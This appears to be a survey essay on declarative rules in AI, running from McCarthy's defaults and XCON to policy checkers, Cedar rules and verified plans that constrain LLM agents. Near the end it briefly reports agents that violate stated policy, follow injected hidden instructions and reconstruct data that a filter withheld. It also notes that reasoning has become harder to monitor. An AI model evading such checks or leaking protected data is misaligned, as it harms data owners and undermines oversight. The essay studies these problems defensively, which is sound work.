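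The programmer could instead rewrite premise 17 so that it has an extra condition:

x ∧ canachult(x, prog(y, z), w) ∧ want(w) ∧ ¬forbidden(y) → do(y)

If x holds, and a plan leads from x to something the man wants, and the first step isn't forbidden, the program should take that step. In a monotonic logic, though, the program must prove that the step is not forbidden, so someone has to supply a premise to that effect for every permitted action. If the program circumscribes "forbidden", it assumes that an action is permitted unless its premises imply otherwise. The three versions behave as follows:

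| Rule for acting | With no prohibition | After someone prohibits the walk |
|---|---|---|
| Original premise 17 | Derives the instruction to walk | Still derives it, and holds a contradiction |
| New condition, no defaults | Derives nothing until told that walking is permitted | Derives nothing, or holds a contradiction if already told that walking is permitted |
| New condition, with "forbidden" circumscribed | Derives the instruction to walk | Withdraws the instruction |

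Only the last version lets someone correct the program just by adding a sentence. But the programmer had to foresee that people would want to prohibit actions, and had to write the condition in advance.

The correction also rules out only the direct walk from the desk to the car. Suppose the premises place a kitchen in the man's home. He can walk from his desk to the kitchen, and from there to the car. Neither walk is forbidden, so the program can derive the instruction to walk to the kitchen. To keep him away from the car, someone would have to forbid him from reaching it by any route.

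Defaults have other drawbacks. The program can accept that walking is permitted only after establishing that its premises don't imply a prohibition. With first-order premises, the search for an answer may never end. Even without quantifiers, deciding what follows by default appears to be harder than deciding what follows in classical logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that nonmonotonicity is "no magic path to efficient reasoning".

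Defaults also make conclusions harder to trace. In 1979 Doyle described a truth maintenance system, which records what supports each of a program's beliefs and uses this record to determine which beliefs to withdraw. A belief's support may include the absence of another belief. The support for walking to the car would then include the fact that nothing implies it is prohibited. A person can check a classical derivation using only the premises it cites, but needs all the premises to check that none of them imply a prohibition, alone or together.

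McCarthy called the general property he wanted elaboration tolerance. In *Elaboration Tolerance*, McCarthy (2003) defines a formalism as elaboration tolerant to the extent that it is convenient to modify a set of facts expressed in it "to take into account new phenomena or changed circumstances". The simplest change is adding a sentence, followed by changing the value of a parameter and then by giving a predicate or function a new argument. McCarthy thought that English has good elaboration tolerance when people use it with their background knowledge, and that AI programs would need much more elaboration tolerance to reach human level.

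He tested the idea on about 20 variants of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Three digits can represent the puzzle compactly by giving the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle starts at 331, and the goal is 000. If one missionary and one cannibal cross first, the next state is 220. This makes the search easy, and adding a fourth missionary only changes a number. But if only one of the missionaries can row, the digits can't show which bank he is on, so someone has to design a new representation.

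Elaboration tolerance is a matter of degree, and McCarthy's definition provides no way to measure it. The degree depends on what counts as convenient and on which changes people turn out to need. The history of large rule-based programs gives some idea of both.

### XCON and the British Nationality Act

The Digital Equipment Corporation sold computers whose parts customers chose themselves, so almost every order was different. From January 1980, the company regularly used a program called R1, and later XCON, to work out which parts were missing and how to fit the roughly 90 components together. John McDermott (1981), in *The Formative Years*, describes how he built it. (He is not the Drew McDermott who criticised logicism.)

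The first version of R1, ready by April 1979, took three person-months and had about 250 rules, enough to configure simple orders. By the end of September 1979, R1 had about 750. It thus needed twice as many rules for special situations as for the basic task, as the qualification problem would lead us to expect. Six experts then checked its work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix.

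At that stage, adding knowledge was straightforward once the experts had supplied it. Each rule included a description of the situations it applied to. If a general rule and a more specific one both applied, the program used the specific one. A new rule could therefore override an old one without anyone editing it, much as a new premise can override a default.

This eventually stopped being enough. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so the company developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the program in it. Wright (1993), who described a configuration program at AT&T, thought the most serious drawback of the approach was the effort of keeping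 the rules up to date, consistent and valid.

The figures show that people can have every rule in front of them and still find a program difficult to correct. Rules may be no harder to maintain than ordinary code, though, since the company kept changing its products and much of this work would have been necessary in any programming language.

MYCIN's rule authors gradually came to use "significant" both for evidence of infection and for cultures free of contamination. This did not harm MYCIN's performance, but Clancey points out that vague rules are hard to understand and modify. When his group reorganised the rules, they needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the rules were for.

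Legislation avoids some of these problems because its rules are already written down and have official authority. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Sergot, Kowalski and colleagues translated much of the 1981 Act into Prolog. Under one of the Act's main rules, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother is a citizen or settled there.

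A trace of the program's reasoning can end at the relevant section of the Act. For a legal conclusion, this is a better stopping place than MYCIN's tetracycline rule, because courts apply the section on Parliament's authority. Minsky's difficulty of finding true premises is also smaller, because the Act makes the rules true. But the program still needs the facts of each case, and a person has to judge whether an applicant meets the Act's vague conditions, such as being of good character.

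Reading one rule alone can still mislead. When the program appeared, a definition elsewhere in the Act counted a man as a father only of his legitimate children. A reader who took "father" in its ordinary sense would have reached the wrong conclusion about a child with an unmarried British father and a foreign mother who was not settled in the country.

The Act also contains a default. It presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom was born there to a parent who was a citizen or settled, unless the contrary is shown. Prolog can express this because it can treat any statement it cannot prove as false. The program then concludes that the baby is a citizen, and withdraws this conclusion if someone adds contrary evidence about the parents. Treating all missing information this way would be wrong. A program that took a missing record of a mother's citizenship to mean that she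 was not a citizen could wrongly deny citizenship to her child.

Adding a new rule is enough when a change in the law extends citizenship, but not when it restricts it. Since 2010, a child born in the United Kingdom has also been a citizen if a parent is a member of the armed forces, and a programmer can add this without changing any earlier rule. The 1981 Act restricted citizenship. Until it came into force in 1983, almost everyone born in the country was a citizen, whatever their parents' status. Adding the new rule to a program that still contained the old one would have changed nothing, because the program could still use the old rule to prove that the people the Act excluded were citizens.

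## Declarative constraints on systems that learn

A language model that books flights or edits files has no list of premises that someone could amend. People can still write a declarative constraint for it, which is an explicit sentence about which actions or outcomes are required, allowed or forbidden, kept apart from the procedure that applies it. They can use such a sentence in three ways:

- A separate program checks each action against the rule before the action goes ahead.
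- Someone proves in advance that a design or a plan satisfies the rule.
- A developer trains the model on the rule as a written principle.

Checking an action against a rule yields a conclusion about that action, while a proof yields a conclusion about every action that a design allows. Both conclusions are deduced from the rule. Training a model on a principle changes what it tends to do, but nothing about its behaviour can be deduced from the principle.

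### Checking each action

A language model that acts by calling tools, such as a function that sends an email or cancels a booking, is called an agent. A rule checker sits between the model and its tools. The model chooses an action by whatever means it has learned, and the checker uses deduction only to determine whether the action goes ahead. The Advice Taker would have used deduction to choose the action itself.

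Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for such rules. One of their rules for a household robot has three parts:

- **Trigger:** the robot is about to pour something.
- **Check:** the target is not on a list of things that may get wet.
- **Enforcement:** stop.

A rule can also trigger a question to the user, a predefined action, or a request for the model to reconsider. The last option returns the decision to the model the rule was supposed to constrain.

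Wang and colleagues also gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories the rules flagged nothing, because the agent's code did not contain the flaw it had been told to include. In the other categories, the rules flagged about 91% of the programs. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, so about one flag in six was unnecessary. Checking the conditions took about 3 milliseconds, and an average run took 25 seconds. But the researchers wrote the rules from the test set's descriptions of the risks, so the results are weak evidence of how the rules would handle dangers that nobody has described.

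When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. Some of its rules were too narrow and protected only the sensitive files mentioned in its examples. Others were too broad, including one that banned pouring altogether, so the robot could not water a plant.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, studied the errors a model makes when it translates a company's written policy into rules. A shop's policy required the agent to identify each customer at the start. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two for identifying customers, until the agent had identified the customer. A simple program can detect this error by comparing the tools a rule blocks with the tools that can satisfy its condition. Checks of this kind repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an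 airline and 13% of those for the shop, without a theorem prover.

They do not show whether a rule has the right meaning. A telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model wrote a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time an agent should send one. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by applying the rule to recorded conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

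With the corrected rules, the airline agent's violations fell from 234 of 353 data-changing calls to 3 of 116, while the number of calls that followed the policy fell only from 119 to 113. In the shop, violations fell from 188 of 611 calls to 40 of 582.

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, also filter what the agent receives. Their program can remove records or fields from a tool's response before the model reads it. The owner of the data sets the widest permissions, and whoever builds an agent can add only rules that narrow them.

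| Test | Failure counted | Failures without and with rules | Tasks completed without and with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, household robot | Robot carries out a dangerous instruction | 0–79%, depending on the hazard; 0% | 58.6%; 54.3% |
| Yu and colleagues, banking | Attacker's hidden instruction succeeds | 46.5%; 0% | 79.2%; 70.8% |
| Millstone and colleagues, office software | Protected data exposed or forbidden change made | 57.6%; 0.2% | 79.1%; 60.9% |

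For the robot and the bank, the last column covers only harmless tasks. The drop in banking could be due to chance, since there were only 16 such tasks. Millstone and colleagues also found that the agent completed more tasks both usefully and safely with the rules. Like Yu and colleagues, they were testing their own company's software. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) concludes that such rules can prevent many violations without making agents less useful. The effect on usefulness depends on the rules and the tasks, since Yu and colleagues' airline agent completed more tasks with its rules, while the agents in the table completed fewer.

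A high blocking rate does not by itself show that a policy works well, since a single rule against all changes would block 100% of them. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a model translate an 88-rule hospital policy into Cedar, Amazon Web Services' language for access rules. Cedar's tools can find contradictory rules and rules that never apply. On ordinary tasks, the translated rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record. Many of the blocks came from a rule that the agent must get confirmation first, but the researchers applied the rules to recorded runs, so the agent could not respond by asking for confirmation. They did not measure how much useful work the agent could still do under the rules.

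Models translate policies into Cedar more accurately when a verifier checks their attempts against a target that someone has reviewed. In *AutoCedar* (2026), this method produced rules equivalent to independently written ones in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the rules directly.

Cedar evaluates each request separately and keeps no history. But according to *PolicyGuard* (2026), 29 of the 43 requirements in an airline policy depend on the conversation or on an earlier step. Another program must therefore track the current state and supply the relevant facts, which brings back the frame problem. Some conditions also require judgement. In *PROBE* (2026), fixed conditions could check 16 of 20 airline policies, but the other four initially needed a language model as judge, for example to decide whether a customer had explicitly confirmed a change.

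### Never send personal data outside the company

Suppose a company's agent writes to customers and suppliers, and must never send personal data outside the company. Cedar denies every request that no rule permits, as *RAISE* (2026) notes in its summary of the language, and a "forbid" rule overrides any permission. A first attempt needs two rules:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"send", resource);

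forbid (principal, action == Action::"send", resource)
when { resource.personal && context.recipientOutside };
```

The agent may send any document unless it is labelled personal and the recipient is outside the company. The checker needs only these two facts, and the model cannot override the rule by arguing for an exception.

Now the agent copies the record of a customer, Ada. Her record keeps its label, because copying does not remove labels. But the copy is a new document that nobody has labelled, so the agent can send it to a supplier. The label has to survive copying, and the programmer can ensure this with a successor state axiom, where copy(e, d) creates d as a copy of e:

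Personal(d, result(a, s)) ↔ a = label(d) ∨ ∃e (a = copy(e, d) ∧ Personal(e, s)) ∨ (Personal(d, s) ∧ a ≠ unlabel(d))

After an action, a document has the label if someone has just labelled it, if it is a new copy of a labelled document, or if it already had the label and nobody has removed it.

A summary causes a ramification problem. If the agent reads Ada's record and describes her debts in an email, the email contains personal data, but no one has copied or labelled anything. The programmer could label everything the agent writes after it reads a labelled document, but this would also label a harmless sentence giving the total number of customers.

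Then Ada asks for her own record. The rule would block the reply, so the programmer adds an exception to the end of the "forbid" rule:

```
unless { context.recipient == resource.subject
         && context.identityConfirmed };
```

Each column of the table adds one change to the previous version:

| What the agent tries to send | Right decision | Labels only | Copies keep the label | Later writing gets the label | Exception for the customer |
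|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's record, to a supplier | Block | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| A copy of her record, to a supplier | Block | **Allow** | Block | Block | Block |
| A summary of her debts, to a supplier | Block | **Allow** | **Allow** | Block | Block |
| Her record, to Ada | Allow | **Block** | **Block** | **Block** | Allow |
| The number of customers, to a supplier | Allow | Allow | Allow | **Block** | **Block** |

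The bold entries are mistakes, and the final version still has one. The qualification problem also applies to the prohibition, because more exceptions will arise, such as Ada's lawyer, a court order or the firm that handles the company's payroll.

Allowing all totals would not be safe either, because a total can reveal something about one person if the group is small enough. In one of Millstone and colleagues' trials, the agent used the number of rows in filtered results to find out something the filter was hiding. In four others, the agent's final answer contained a protected value that it had reconstructed without ever receiving it.

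Yu and colleagues measured how broadening a rule about recipients affected both attacks and ordinary tasks. For the messaging program Slack, the original rule depended on an input that Slack's tools didn't have, so it never blocked anything. Its broader replacement allowed the agent to write only to targets the user had named. Successful attacks fell from 15 of 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

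### Duties

A checker can stop an agent from sending Ada's record to a supplier, but it cannot make the agent answer her request. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it. Blocking individual actions can't ensure that the agent ever reads the file.

Kalala and colleagues, whose example of a door that must be locked again came up earlier, write such duties into the situation calculus. They add a fluent, O(s′, s), which means roughly that s′ is a situation in which the agent has met all the duties it has in s. A sentence φ is obligatory in s if it is true in all of these alternatives:

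Oblg(φ, s) ↔ ∀s′ (O(s′, s) → φ(s′))

Because O is a fluent, it can have a successor state axiom, which must cover three kinds of action:

- **An action that creates a duty.** Unlocking the door keeps only the alternatives in which the door gets locked. "The door is locked" is then true in all of them, so it is obligatory.
- **An action that leaves duties alone.** If the agent walks to another door, it also does so in each alternative, and the duty to lock the first door persists.
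- **An action that ends a duty.** Locking a door creates a duty to notify the manager, and notifying the manager ends it.

Ada's request could likewise create a duty to send her the record. The duty would persist while the agent did other work and end when the agent sent the record. Without an exception to the prohibition, the agent could not obey both rules.

The axiom for ending duties seems to contain a mistake. When the agent notifies the manager, the axiom is supposed to keep only alternatives in which the manager has not been notified. By the definition above, the agent would then be obliged not to notify the manager. To end the duty without creating the opposite one, the axiom must keep some alternatives in which the manager has been notified and some in which the manager has not.

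The axioms also do not make the agent act. The agent could put off locking the door forever without breaking its duty, because the duty has no deadline. Kalala and colleagues leave violations, and the further duties that violations create, to future work.

### Proving that a design meets its specification

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argued that systems that could do great harm need proof of safety in advance, because testers cannot cover every situation. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may also give an upper limit on the probability of harm. The proof doesn't have to cover a trained model's internal workings, because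 a verifier can instead check each plan the model produces.

The world model has the same role as the effect axioms in earlier sections, so it is open to Minsky's objection that true premises are hard to find. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that a proof about a model is not a proof about the world, and that nobody can model systems such as the human body in enough detail. Defenders can reply that a world model may include uncertainty, and that an explicit model at least lets people examine its assumptions. This is an advantage over testing alone, but including uncertainty does not ensure that the model covers a wide enough range of possibilities.

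Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, uses a formula from software engineering that makes the dependence clear:

S, K ⊢ R

The specification S and knowledge K about the surroundings together imply the requirement R. For a lift, S might be that the controller sends the right signal, and R that the lift arrives at the right floor. R does not follow from S unless K includes the fact that the motor obeys the signal. For the personal-data rule:

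- **S:** The sending tool blocks every labelled document addressed to an outsider.
- **K:** Every document that contains personal data has the label, and data can leave the company only through the sending tool.
- **R:** No personal data leaves the company.

The requirement R follows from the specification S and the assumptions K together. The exception for Ada would need to be in both S and R. Even if a programmer verifies S completely, the company can still leak data if someone forgets to label a document or the agent can post to a website. Park argues that a specification for an agent can't be fixed in advance because user requests are too vague, but supports this only with conceptual examples.

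A system by He and colleagues proves properties of plans in a narrower setting. The model writes its plan as a small program with branches, and the Dafny verifier checks that every tool call meets its preconditions, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy. For example, the verifier rejects a plan that cancels a flight reservation if the customer booked it within the last 24 hours, because the plan never checks whether the customer has already flown part of the trip.

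However, a correct plan did not ensure correct behaviour. On 50 airline tasks, verifying plans reduced violations only from 13 to 10 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 for Gemini 3 Flash. Some plans remained unverified, and the agent could depart even from a verified plan. Violations fell to zero only when a program also checked each action before the agent took it.

That zero follows from the design, because the program blocks any action that breaks the specifications used to count violations. He and colleagues also corrected and added specifications while they were examining the results. The more informative result is how much work the agents finished, because a system could avoid every violation by doing nothing. These are the figures for Claude Opus 4.6:

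| Tasks | Completed without violations, no checks | Completed without violations, best rival method | Completed without violations, verified plans and checks | Cost per task, no checks | Cost per task, verified plans and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52% | 56% | 88% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Shop | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
| Files and documents | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% | $0.97 | $0.43 |

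The airline and shop tasks cost more because the model made a new plan at each turn of the conversation. The unchecked agent finished 30.2% of the file tasks if violations are ignored, so the checks also blocked some tasks that would otherwise have been finished.

The world model here describes what each tool needs and returns. If a tool's result contradicts its description, the system stops, so it can detect some false premises while it runs. This works for a booking system, where each tool returns a result within moments. It would be much less useful against the slow or irreversible harms that Dalrymple and colleagues want to prevent, because the harm might already have happened by the time an observation contradicted the model.

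### Principles used in training

Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and use these documents in training. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude uses the document to produce training examples and rank possible responses. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and has trained some models to recall the text of its safety policies and reason about it before answering.

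Anthropic's constitution mostly favours good judgement over strict rules. Anthropic acknowledges that rules make behaviour more predictable and violations easier to identify, but argues that people writing rules often fail to anticipate a situation, and that following rules rigidly can lead to bad results. This is the qualification problem, and Anthropic responds by having the model learn the exceptions so that nobody has to list them.

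The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. They limit only Claude's own actions and do not require it to stop others, so Claude can always obey all of them at once by refusing to act. Duties cannot always all be met this way, as the conflict over Ada's record shows.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, so a company's instructions override a user's, and OpenAI's most basic rules override both. It also includes guidelines that apply unless the company or the user indicates otherwise. These resemble default rules with priorities, but the model learns from examples how to weigh them, and no program computes what follows from them.

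For this reason, nobody can deduce from either document what a model will do. Anthropic's constitution says that training is imperfect and that Claude may not fit the description in every respect, and OpenAI wrote in a 2025 version of the Model Spec that its released models did not yet fully reflect it. Yu and colleagues' airline agent had the whole policy in its instructions, but without the checker, about two-thirds of its data-changing calls violated that policy. The model had not been trained on the policy, so this is only indirect evidence about training, but it shows that a model can be given a rule and still break it often.

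A model trained on the personal-data rule might handle Ada's case better than the Cedar rules do. Without an axiom for any of these, it could recognise that a summary of her debts is personal, that the number of customers usually isn't, and that she may see her own record. But if it sends the summary to a supplier anyway, no one can trace the mistake to a false premise. The developer can train it further, but then has to test whether its other behaviour has changed. The model's written reasoning is not a derivation, because no rule of inference has to justify its steps or connect them to the action. OpenAI also said in September 2026 that monitorability, which is how well people can detect misbehaviour from such reasoning and other outputs, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

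The company can combine the two methods. The checker would block labelled records and their copies, whatever the model's output, and the model would classify the summaries as harmful or harmless. This avoids labelling everything the agent writes, so the agent can tell a supplier how many customers there are. But nothing would stop a summary that the model wrongly classifies as harmless, including one it wrote because a supplier's email contained hidden instructions.
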